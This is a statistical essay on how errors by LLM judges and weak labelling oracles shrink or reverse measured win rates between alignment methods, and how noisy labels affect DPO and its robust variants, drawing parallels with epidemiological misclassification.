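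## Working out what judge errors do to a comparison

A judge's accuracy describes single verdicts, but a comparison of alignment methods adds up hundreds or thousands of them. Some errors cancel in the total and others accumulate. Researchers can work out which by calculating how errors in individual verdicts change the win rates. This calculation applies to scoring finished models. Errors in training labels act differently because they change the models themselves.

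### From the true win rate to the judged one

Let θ be a method's true win rate, the share of prompts on which people really prefer its answer to the reference answer. The judge can award the method a win in two ways: the answer truly wins and the judge recognises this, or the answer truly loses and the judge gets it wrong. Sensitivity is how often the judge is right when the method's answer truly wins, and specificity is how often it is right when the answer truly loses. If there are no ties, the judged win rate *p* is therefore

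$$p = \text{sensitivity}\cdot\theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta) = J\theta + (1-\text{specificity})$$

where *J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1. *J* is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply this formula to pairwise win rates.

Suppose people prefer method A's answer to the reference on 60% of prompts and method B's on 55%. The judge is right 65% of the time whichever answer is better, so *J* is 0.30. Over 1,000 prompts, A truly wins 600, and the judge marks 390 of these as wins. A truly loses the other 400, and the judge marks 140 of these as wins. A's judged win rate is therefore 0.530, and the same calculation gives 0.515 for B. B gets more false wins than A because it has more true losses that the judge can mark incorrectly.

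Both rates moved towards 50%, but that isn't true of every judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the win rate at which the two kinds of error balance:

$$\theta^* = \frac{1-\text{specificity}}{(1-\text{sensitivity})+(1-\text{specificity})}$$

The judge overestimates the win rates of methods whose true win rate is below θ* and underestimates those of methods above it. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, θ* is 0.75, so a method with a true win rate of 60% appears to win 66% of the time. A judged win rate above 50% therefore doesn't establish that people prefer the method to the reference.

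### The order survives but the gap shrinks

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both methods, the term (1 − specificity) cancels when researchers subtract one judged win rate from the other:

$$p_A - p_B = J(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

In the example, a true gap of 5 points becomes a judged gap of 1.5. The better method stays ahead on average whenever *J* is above 0. A judge that correctly labels 95% of wins but only 10% of losses has a *J* of 0.05 and still ranks the methods correctly, given enough data. At *J* = 0 both methods get the same judged win rate, and below 0 the order reverses.

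This part of the defence that every method faced the same oracle is sound, but it holds only on average, and a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance.

### The cost in comparisons

For two independent samples, the number of comparisons each method needs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{2\,(p_A-p_B)^2} \approx \frac{3.92}{J^2(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The formula uses a variance of 1/4, the largest a yes-or-no outcome can have, which is close to correct for win rates near 50%. A and B each need about 1,570 comparisons with perfect verdicts and about 17,400 with the judge that is right 65% of the time. The number grows with 1/*J*² because halving a gap quadruples the sample required to detect it.

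| Judge's accuracy on wins and losses alike | J | Judged gap, in points | Comparisons per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 39,200 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 17,400 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6,300 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4,400 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2,450 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1,570 |

Researchers who ignore this penalty will usually miss the difference between the methods, and will sometimes rank them in the wrong order. If they collect 1,570 comparisons per method with the 65% judge, they have about a 13% chance of a significant result. B, the worse method, comes out ahead by chance in about one experiment in five, compared with about two in a thousand with perfect verdicts and the same sample size.

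Judge calls are cheap, but benchmarks contain a limited number of prompts. With 817 prompts, the size of TruthfulQA, a comparison can reliably detect a true gap of about 7 points if the verdicts are perfect. With the 65% accurate judge, the true gap would have to be about 23 points. Asking the judge about the same pairs again helps only if its verdicts vary at random, and not if it consistently mistakes confident answers for correct ones.

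Rescaling doesn't make the true gap easier to detect. A researcher who knows *J* can divide the judged gap by it to recover the true gap on average, but this also divides the standard error by *J*. This is why Chen and colleagues' formula for the variance of such a corrected win rate contains the factor 1/*J*².

Small gaps are common enough for this to matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that people's preferences were within 10 points of an even split for 17.6% of the chatbot pairs with at least 200 human votes on Chatbot Arena. The tenth-percentile margin, measured from an even split, was 8.2 points, which takes about 395 human judgments to detect with 90% probability. On MT-Bench, a curated set of questions, it was 4.7 points, which takes 1,175. These are best-case figures because the study discarded ties. A judge that compares the two models' answers directly,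 is right 65% of the time and favours neither model would need about 4,400 and 13,100 verdicts to detect the same margins.

### Using the same prompts for both methods

The figure of 17,400 assumes that A and B answer different prompts. Researchers normally give both methods the same prompts, which reduces the number needed because some of the chance variation then affects both. For example, A and B will both tend to lose on a prompt with an unusually strong reference answer, and this shared loss cancels out when they are compared. If the two methods' outcomes have a correlation of ρ across prompts, the required number of prompts is multiplied by roughly 1 − ρ. With perfect verdicts and a correlation of 0.5, 785 prompts would be enough instead of 1,570.

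Most of this benefit disappears with a weak judge if its errors on the two methods' answers are independent. The correlation between the judged outcomes is then about *J*²ρ. For the 65% judge, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.045, and the number of prompts needed falls from 17,400 to about 16,600.

The saving is larger when the judge makes the same mistake about both methods. If it overrates a particular reference answer, it may wrongly mark down both A and B, and this error also drops out of the difference. If such shared mistakes gave the judged outcomes a correlation of 0.5, about 8,700 prompts would be enough. Researchers can calculate the correlation from the verdicts they already have. Shared prompts reduce only the random part of the error, so they don't correct for a judge that treats the two methods differently.

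### A judge that favours one method's style

Now suppose that B writes in a style the judge likes. Length is the best-known candidate, but a confident tone or a particular layout would do just as well. On A's answers the judge's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.65. On B's, its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity 0.60, because it is more willing to say that B won whether or not B deserved to. B's judged win rate is now

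$$p_B = 0.70 \times 0.55 + 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.565$$

A still scores 0.530, so the worse method leads by 3.5 points. This error is method-dependent, meaning that its rate or direction differs between the methods compared.

Calculating the judge's accuracy separately for each method doesn't expose the problem, because the judge is right on 65.0% of A's comparisons and 65.5% of B's, and *J* is 0.30 on both. To see it, a researcher has to separate the judge's errors on wins from its errors on losses.

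More data would make the mistake look more certain. With 17,400 comparisons per method, the sample size from the equal-error formula, B's false lead would be more than six standard errors from zero.

To find out how much favouritism a comparison can tolerate, let β be the extra share of B's comparisons that the judge awards to B whatever the truth. In the example β is 0.05, which raises the sensitivity on B by 5 points and lowers the specificity by the same amount. The judged gap becomes

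$$p_A - p_B = J(\theta_A - \theta_B) - \beta$$

The order reverses when β exceeds *J*(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>), the gap that an unbiased judge would report. The third column of the table therefore also gives the bias threshold for a true gap of 5 points. The threshold is 1.5 points for a judge that is right 65% of the time and 4 points for one that is right 90% of the time. The 5-point bias in the example would reverse the order even with the 90% judge. Its sensitivity and specificity on B would be 0.95 and 0.85, and B would score 0.59 against A's 0.58.

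A bias towards the better method exaggerates the gap without changing the order. With a 5-point bias towards A, the 65% judge would turn a true gap of 5 points into a measured gap of 6.5. Equal error rates cannot exaggerate the gap, because *J* cannot exceed 1.

Researchers can check assumed error rates against the judged win rates they already have. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65 on every method, all judged win rates must lie between 0.35 and 0.65, apart from sampling noise. If a method scores 0.75, those error rates do not apply to it. The check catches only large violations, and the 0.565 in the example would pass.

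In its most general form, the result allows *J* to differ between the two methods. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) defines the signed error as the judged rate minus the true rate, and notes that the error in a comparison equals the difference between the two signed errors. In the example, the judge understates A's win rate by 7 points and overstates B's by 1.5, so the comparison is off by 8.5 points and A's true lead of 5 points becomes a deficit of 3.5.

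Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that real judges can change a ranking. They took six chatbots from Chatbot Arena and had language models judge the same pairs of answers that people had voted on. The chatbots' win rates in the human votes ranged from 85.0% for GPT-4 to 20.9% for LLaMA-13B. They repeated the ranking on 100 random subsets, each with 90% of the data. GPT-4.1 reproduced the human order in 86 of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 in seven and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

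Gemini's average rank correlation with the human order was 0.867, the value that results when exactly one of the fifteen pairs of chatbots is reversed. It therefore reversed one pair in essentially every subset. The 100 subsets share most of their data, so these errors are not independent. A different choice of prompts can't explain them, because the people and Gemini judged the same answers. Each chatbot was compared with randomly chosen opponents, so the cause could be favouritism or a different mix of easy and hard comparisons.

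*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) has a small example of an exaggerated gap. It compares code that a program has reconstructed from compiled software with versions that a language model has tidied up. A human rater and a judge both preferred the tidied version in 18 to 20 of 20 pairs, but the gap between the judge's average ratings was 2.8 times as large as the human's. Nearly all the disagreement concerned the untidied code, which is the pattern we would expect if the judge's error depended on the method. However, one rater and 20 pairs provide only weak evidence, and the formula for win rates doesn't apply directly to ratings.

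### A reversal without favouritism

A judge can reverse the order even if it has no preference for either method's style. Suppose its accuracy depends only on how far apart the two answers are in quality. It is right on 55% of close pairs and 95% of clear ones. Method A beats the reference narrowly on 70% of prompts and loses clearly on the other 30%. It might polish the wording of most answers but sometimes refuse a reasonable request. Method B wins clearly on 60% of prompts and loses narrowly on 40%. The judged win rates are

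$$p_A = 0.70 \times 0.55 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.40$$
$$p_B = 0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.75$$

The judge's verdicts give A a win rate of 0.40 instead of its true 0.70, and B a win rate of 0.75 instead of its true 0.60. The judge applied the same rule to both methods, but that doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Most of A's wins were close and all of B's were clear, so the judge's sensitivity is 0.55 on A and 0.95 on B, while its specificity is 0.95 on A and 0.55 on B.

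Rearranging the calculation shows what this judge measures. Its judged win rate equals

$$0.50 + 0.45\,(\text{clear wins} - \text{clear losses}) + 0.05\,(\text{narrow wins} - \text{narrow losses})$$

with wins and losses expressed as shares of all prompts. A clear win counts nine times as much as a narrow one, whereas in the true win rate they count equally.

Some researchers might prefer the judge's version because a method with large wins and small losses may be better if the aim is a high average quality of answers. That is a reason to measure the size of each improvement deliberately. The factor of nine came from how well the judge can tell answers apart, and nobody chose it to reflect how much a clear win should count.

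The example is extreme in that A never wins clearly, but the effect doesn't require extreme accuracies. A judge that is right on 66% of close pairs and 94% of clear ones would still score A at 0.48 and B at 0.70. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) reports that accuracy also varied with the size of the gap when Claude Opus 5.5 compared candidates on a measured scientific property. The model was near chance on close pairs and reached only 65% to 66% on the widest gaps.

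Showing the judge both orders of each pair doesn't remove the problem, but it shows which preferences depend on the order. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested models on passages retrieved by a search engine and recorded a tie whenever the preferred passage changed with the order. Between about 24% and 45% of comparisons were ties, which became more common as the passages got closer in quality. The models rarely preferred the worse passage in both orders.

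Suppose the judge in the example tied on every close pair. If each tie counted as half a win, A would score 0.365 and B 0.77, much as before. If the researchers discarded ties, A would score 0.05 and B 0.95, because they would have removed every prompt on which A won.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that errors on close pairs are mostly harmless. They simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. Judges whose errors were concentrated on pairs far apart in strength recovered the human ranking much less well. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes its log-probability by exactly the gap in strength between the two items, so a mistake on a close pair barely changes the likelihood.

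They also tested six small language models on school texts and student essays. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the school-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its ranking of the texts correlated with the human ranking almost as well, at 0.68 against 0.69. Across all the models and both sets of texts, the quality of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

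This result doesn't rule out the reversal, because the two tasks differ. Brocai and Becker's judges compared each text with many others. A text that narrowly beats its neighbour also clearly beats weaker texts, so the easy comparisons put it in the right place. In a standard comparison of alignment methods, A's answer to a prompt is compared with only one reference answer. If A wins narrowly and the judge misses it, no easier comparison makes up for the error. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more for systems that perform similarly, as two methods applied to the same starting model usually do.

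### The same problem in epidemiology

Medical statisticians worked out most of this theory decades before anyone used a language model as a judge. Their groups of patients correspond to alignment methods, and their imperfect diagnoses correspond to the judge's verdicts. In *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), Irwin Bross asked how wrong diagnoses affect the conclusions researchers draw from significance tests. One of his examples was a large mental-health survey that used a questionnaire because psychiatrists could not examine everyone, which is much the same reason researchers use weak judges.

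Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, give the shrinkage formula in the form used here and credit it to Rubin and colleagues (1956). The observed difference between two disease rates equals the true difference multiplied by *J*, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. They found this somewhat reassuring, because the observed difference could only be smaller than the true one and would have the right sign if each error rate was below 50%. They also noted that the smaller difference weakens the test, and that Rubin and colleagues had published tables of how much to enlarge the sample to compensate. Diamond and Lilienfeld (1962), in *Misclassification errors in 2 x 2 tables with one margin fixed*, discuss studies that fix the size of each group in advance, as researchers do when they choose the number of comparisons per method.

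This reassurance depends on the error rates being the same in both groups. Epidemiologists call this nondifferential misclassification, and call it differential when the rates differ. *The Effects of Misclassification* (Goldberg, 1975) found that the usual assumptions do not hold for real medical screening tests, and that the difference between the groups' false-positive rates caused most of the bias. A likely reason is that most people in a screening programme are healthy, so far more people can receive a false positive than can be missed. Win rates are usually closer to 50%, where a difference in sensitivity causes about as much bias as a difference in specificity.

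A simulation in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* shows that a small difference in how often a test detects infections in each group can determine the direction of the bias. The test never gave a false positive but missed some infections. When it detected 97.5% of infections in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people, the vaccine appeared less effective than it was, with the estimated odds ratio about 9% too high. Swapping the two figures made the vaccine appear more effective than it was, with the ratio about 4% too low.

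Drug trials that classify each patient as a responder or non-responder are the closest medical parallel to a judged win rate. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that nondifferential errors in this classification make a treatment look less effective than it is, provided they are independent of other errors. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* also says that nondifferential errors tend to shrink the measured effect, but warns of exceptions.

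Language-model judges are probably less likely than many medical tests to have equal error rates across the groups being compared. A laboratory assay's errors usually don't depend on whether the patient received the drug or the placebo. But a judge reads the answer, which the alignment method changed, so its errors can depend on the method's style even when the method's name is removed from the prompt.

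### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how often the method truly wins and loses:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{sensitivity}\cdot\theta + \text{specificity}\cdot(1-\theta)$$

If wins and losses are equally common in the validation set, accuracy determines *J*, which is twice the accuracy minus 1. A researcher can then estimate the sample-size penalty, but can't tell whether the judge more often awards false wins or misses true ones. If wins and losses are not equally common, accuracy doesn't determine *J*. For example, if the method truly wins 80% of the pairs, a judge that always awards it the win is 80% accurate but has a *J* of 0.

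Changing a judge's prompt can change the direction of its errors with little effect on its accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had models decide whether answers were accurate. With a basic prompt, they were right 96.6% of the time, and 81% of their errors were lenient, meaning they accepted an answer they should have rejected. With a long prompt containing examples, they were right 96.0% of the time, but only 52% of their errors were lenient. Accuracy on the benchmark's ambiguous items was between 62% and 66%, but these items were rare, so they had little effect on overall accuracy.

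A pooled figure also does not show whether the errors differ between the things being compared. Crayton asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, using six wordings, and had an automatic pipeline flag answers that made unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the pipeline agreed with a reference rater 92.4% of the time, but its false-positive rate was 2.6% under one wording and 33.3% under another. With only 48 answers per wording, some of this spread may be due to chance, and a test did not reject equal rates (*p* = 0.105).

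Crayton then compared wordings on 300 matched cases. A prompt that expressed certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points in the pipeline's ratings, but by 2.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8) in the reference rater's. Two other comparisons kept their direction, and one of them barely changed. The same pipeline was therefore adequate for one comparison and misleading for another. The reference rater was also a language model, so these figures measure disagreement between two automatic raters, not error relative to human ratings.

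Measuring method-dependent error takes many labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates would take about 292 true negatives per condition. In a comparison of methods, that means 292 prompts per method on which that method truly loses. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting the 1.5-point difference that can reverse the order of A and B would take about 13,000 such prompts per method. Without using a judge, people could determine which of the two is better with 1,570 comparisons per method.

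## Labelling training data with a weak oracle

When a weak oracle prefers the worse answer in a training pair, DPO makes that answer more probable and the better one less probable. Mislabelled pairs affect some alignment methods more than others, so a method that ranks first with accurate labels can rank second with inaccurate ones.

In DPO, each pair's pull on the next update is proportional to σ(−*u*), where the margin *u* is the difference inside σ in the loss and is positive when the policy has moved towards the labelled winner. Suppose the policy has learned to favour the better answer by a margin of 2. If the label is correct, the pull is σ(−2), or 0.12. If the oracle mislabelled the pair, *u* is −2 and the pull is 0.88, which is about seven times as strong and in the wrong direction.

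### What random flips do to DPO

The simplest model of a weak oracle starts from correct labels and reverses each one with probability ε, whatever the prompt and answers. Let *p* be the probability that the first answer wins under the correct labels. It wins under the noisy labels if it truly won and the label survived, or if it truly lost and the label flipped:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon$$

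A preference of 0.9 becomes 0.82 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.66 at 30%. DPO fits its margin to the log-odds of *q*, which are log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). If the first answer is certain to win, *p* is 1 and the fitted log-odds stop at

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20 when 10% of labels are flipped, and at 0.85 when 30% are. At these margins, the many small gradients from correct labels balance the fewer, larger gradients from flipped ones. Without flips, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

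As long as ε is below 0.5, *q* is above 0.5 whenever *p* is. With enough data, DPO would still learn which response in each pair is better, but with less confidence. The factor 1 − 2ε also shrinks judged win rates, and in both cases a larger sample is needed to compensate. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) estimates that a version of DPO designed for noisy labels needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean ones. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

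The ceiling describes an average over many similar pairs. Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, and a large policy trained for several passes over the data can memorise individual labels, including the mistakes. Researchers should therefore report the length of training along with the flip rate.

### How other losses respond

Two variants of DPO use the flip rate directly. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, gives weight 1 − ε to the loss for the label as recorded and weight ε to the loss for the reversed label. Robust DPO (rDPO), the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

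$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The rDPO loss, averaged over random flips at rate ε, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. If the policy favours the true winner by a margin of 0.2, the DPO loss is 0.60 for the correct label and 0.80 for the reversed one. At a flip rate of 30%, the rDPO loss is 0.45 if the label is correct and 0.95 if it is flipped. The average is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.60, the same as the DPO loss for the correct label.

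Two other methods replace the logarithm in DPO. IPO penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which stops pushing once the margin reaches 1. The table shows the margin that minimises each loss on a pair with a certain winner, assuming that cDPO and rDPO use the true flip rate. (It leaves out SLiC's separate regularisation term.)

| Loss | No flips | 10% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
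|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no limit | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| cDPO | no limit | 1.52 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SLiC | 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| rDPO | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The losses use different scales, so only the change along each row matters. SLiC's target doesn't change. cDPO's target is lower than DPO's because cDPO softens labels that the flips have already softened.

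Chowdhury and colleagues tested all five losses on the film-review task, where a sentiment classifier supplies the true reward. They trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs and flipped each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.90 for SLiC, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO reached 0.99 with clean labels. The ranking depended on when training stopped, and after 400 steps DPO was last, at 0.72.

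PPO also reached 0.99 with clean labels, but only 0.78 when 40% of the labels were flipped. A researcher comparing DPO with PPO would find the two methods tied with an accurate oracle but DPO clearly ahead with a very inaccurate one. Softening the labels raised PPO's reward from 0.78 to 0.87 but lowered DPO's from 0.88 to 0.83. The paper's standard deviations describe the spread of rewards among generated reviews, not among repeated training runs, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

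### Why a comparison with robust DPO needs an error rate

With clean labels, the correct ε is 0. The second term of the rDPO loss then disappears and the first becomes the ordinary DPO loss, so the two methods are the same. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO finished at 0.99 and DPO at 0.88. A claim that robust DPO beats DPO therefore means little without the label error rate.

The result also depends on the rate that the researchers enter into the loss. If the true rate is ε and they assume ε̂, training behaves on average as if the flip rate were

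$$\frac{\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon}{1 - 2\hat\varepsilon}$$

Assuming a noise rate of 10% when the true rate is 30% leaves an effective rate of 25%, so most of the noise remains. If the labels are clean, the same assumption gives an effective rate of −12.5%. The loss then falls without limit as the policy moves away from the losing answer, so an overestimate encourages extreme policies.

The true flip rate in Anthropic's dialogue data is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on test pairs. With a Llama-2-7B policy and GPT-4 as the evaluation oracle, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. This is some evidence that rDPO helps on that dataset. But rDPO had an extra setting, chosen for its results, and the experiment does not show what would happen with an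 oracle that is wrong more or less often.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A real oracle's mistakes are rarely random. Suppose two oracles each mislabel 20% of pairs. The first flips labels at random, while the second mislabels all the pairs in which the worse answer sounds more confident, and only those pairs.

With the first oracle, DPO moves towards the better answer on all kinds of pairs, up to a ceiling of 1.39. With the second, the flip rate is 0 on most pairs and 100% on the rest. On the flipped pairs, *q* equals 1 − *p*, so the policy learns the reverse of the true preference at full strength. It learns to sound confident just as it would learn something people actually want, and more data reinforces this behaviour.

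On the mislabelled kind of pair, robust DPO with ε set to 0.2 pushes the policy towards the worse answer harder than ordinary DPO does, because it assumes that 80% of those labels are correct. Its average loss on these pairs is 1.33 times the loss for the wrong preference minus 0.33 times the loss for the right one.

Some newer methods estimate each pair's reliability separately. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability vary between pairs. A pair has no influence when its estimated flip probability is 0.5, and the update can reverse direction above that. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 and lowers it when the fitted policy strongly contradicts the label.

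Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on this approach. Suppose researchers know the true margin *d* of a pair, and its label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. Any rule that uses that single label to decide whether it was flipped will be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e<sup>|*d*|</sup>). This minimum error rate is 27% for a margin of 1 and 5% for a margin of 3, so flips on close pairs are mostly undetectable.

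Consistent errors are harder to find because a policy that has learned the oracle's bias agrees with the biased labels. The paper's recovery guarantees require the initial DPO fit to point in the correct direction. Reversing every label and replacing every weight *w* with 1 − *w* would also leave the objective's value unchanged. Data from an oracle that was always wrong would therefore fit as well as data from a perfect one, and only outside evidence could distinguish the two.

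### Simulated teachers with different faults

Researchers who train simulated robots from preferences faced this problem before it became common in work on language models. They often tested algorithms with a simulated teacher that always preferred the behaviour with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, added five faulty teachers, each differing from the perfect one in a single respect:

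| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of the correct labels at random |
| Stoc | Samples from a Bradley-Terry probability, so most errors fall on close pairs |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |
| Skip | Gives no label when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the rewards are similar |

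B-Pref compared two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers and often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most environments. On a difficult four-legged walking task, labels that included ties and skipped pairs were more useful than perfect labels on every pair. Label smoothing, the idea behind cDPO, did not help with wrong labels.

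These results are from 2021 and involve no language models, so they can't establish which alignment method tolerates a weak judge. The design is still useful because it changes one fault at a time and scores every policy with the true reward, so the cause of a drop in performance is clear. Later researchers kept using it, and *RIME* (2024) tests its method with these teachers.

Recent studies of language models mostly vary the rate at which preference labels are flipped at random. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) compares several methods at flip rates of 10% and 20%. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped. DPO's performance fell steadily as the rate rose. Their own method's win rate did not fall, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels.

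That last result suggests that the method's advantage comes only partly from repairing the added flips. The original labels may have contained mistakes, or reducing the weight of contradicted pairs may help even when the labels are right. A comparison should therefore include every method at a flip rate of zero. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) goes beyond uniform flips to noise that depends on the content of the answers, and uses DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO as baselines.

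### When weak labels appear to beat human ones

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, study the errors of a real weak oracle. In one experiment, they trained OPT-125M as a reward model on 30% of Anthropic's human-labelled pairs and used it to label the other 70%. They then used DPO to train OPT-1.3B, a policy ten times larger, on those labels. For the human baseline, they trained the same kind of policy on the human labels for that 70%.

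The authors define a pair's confidence as 2(σ(Δ) − 0.5), where Δ is the difference between the annotator's scores for the two answers. Confidence is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.46 when they differ by 1 and 0.91 when they differ by 3. The authors measure results with gold reward accuracy (GRA), the share of prompts on which a separate pretrained reward model scores the trained policy's answer above the answer of the supervised model it started from. Despite its name, GRA is a win rate against the starting model and does not measure agreement with human labels.

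Averaged over harmlessness data, helpfulness data and the two combined, GRA was 66.7% with all the weak labels, 70.0% with only the most confident 30% of them, and 65.7% with human labels. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen annotator and a 7-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 60.8%, 66.9% and 60.4%. The OPT annotator agreed with human labels on only 64% to 69% of pairs. If its disagreements were random flips of correct labels, matching the human baseline would take roughly ten times as much data.

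"Better than human labels" here means that a reward model preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's more often than it did when the policy was trained on human labels. This could be because the weak annotator removes noise, since a model fitted to thousands of people's labels can learn what they have in common and ignore individual lapses. But the annotator and the reward model that scores the policies may also share preferences that people lack.

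The 30% subset of confident pairs differs from the human baseline in its pairs as well as its labels, because it leaves out close calls. Training on human labels for the same confident pairs would show how much of the improvement comes from easier pairs. The starting models may differ too, because each policy first learned to imitate the answers chosen by its own label source. If GRA compares each policy with its own starting model, the policy trained on human labels could be compared with a stronger model.

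Another result suggests that GRA depends on more than how well labels match human judgments. Afzali and colleagues compared their way of training the annotator with an earlier method by Tao and Li. On the combined Anthropic data, an OPT-125M annotator trained with the earlier method agreed with human labels 52.1% of the time, close to chance. A 13-billion-parameter policy trained on its labels still achieved a GRA of 56.7%, compared with 56.9% when trained on human labels.

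The authors offer several kinds of evidence for their interpretation. GPT-4 preferred policies trained with confidence-weighted weak labels more often than those trained with human labels in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset, method and model family, so the result is less likely to depend on the biases of one reward model. They also compared two 7-billion-parameter policies directly, which avoids the problem of different starting models. The reward model scored the policy trained on weak labels higher on more than half of the prompts in all four datasets.

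They also examined pairs on which the annotator and the human label disagreed. In one low-confidence case, both answers were "You're welcome", so the human label carried no information and it was sensible to give it almost no weight. In a high-confidence case, where someone asked which foods curb appetite, the annotator chose an answer that listed foods, while the human rater preferred one about drinking water and exercise. These examples make the authors' explanation plausible, but a few pairs cannot show how often the annotator is right when it disagrees with people. GPT-4 and the reward model are also not substitutes for human raters.

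The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the main results come from single training runs. For OPT-1.3B with human labels on the combined data, the paper gives a GRA of 64.4% in the comparison of confidence thresholds and 71.5% in the comparison of policy sizes. This 7.1-point difference is larger than the 4.4-point average advantage of the confident labels over human ones. The abstract's claim that 20% of the human annotations can outperform all of them is based on a 0.6-point difference (70.3% against 69.7%).

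### The label source can change the order of methods

Afzali and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, IPO and rDPO on each set of labels. The table shows the average GRA over three datasets for the 13-billion-parameter OPT policies. The second row uses labels from Tao and Li's annotator. The third uses labels from the newer annotator, with each pair's loss multiplied by the annotator's confidence.

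| Labels | DPO | IPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.4% | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| Weak | 57.9% | 57.9% | 55.5% |
| Weak, weighted by confidence | 60.3% | 61.5% | 62.7% |

Robust DPO (rDPO) ranked last with human labels and first with confidence-weighted ones. It also moved from last to first with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen policies, although its final lead over IPO was only 0.1 points. When GPT-4 was the judge, rDPO ranked last or tied for last with human labels and first with confidence-weighted ones in both model families. The gaps are small and each result comes from a single run, but a paper that used only one of these label sources could have recommended a different method. The experiments used an assumed flip rate of 10% for rDPO, although the annotators disagreed with human labels on about a third of pairs.

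The researchers also tested consistent errors, in one experiment by deliberately mislabelling harmful answers as preferred in part of the annotator's training data. When the mislabelled examples made up 5% of the data, the policy trained with Tao and Li's method had a GRA of 70.1% on harmlessness prompts, against 69.3% with confidence weighting. At 20%, the figures were 62.2% and 65.1%. Both policies picked up the annotator's bias, and the order of the two methods reversed as the error rate grew.

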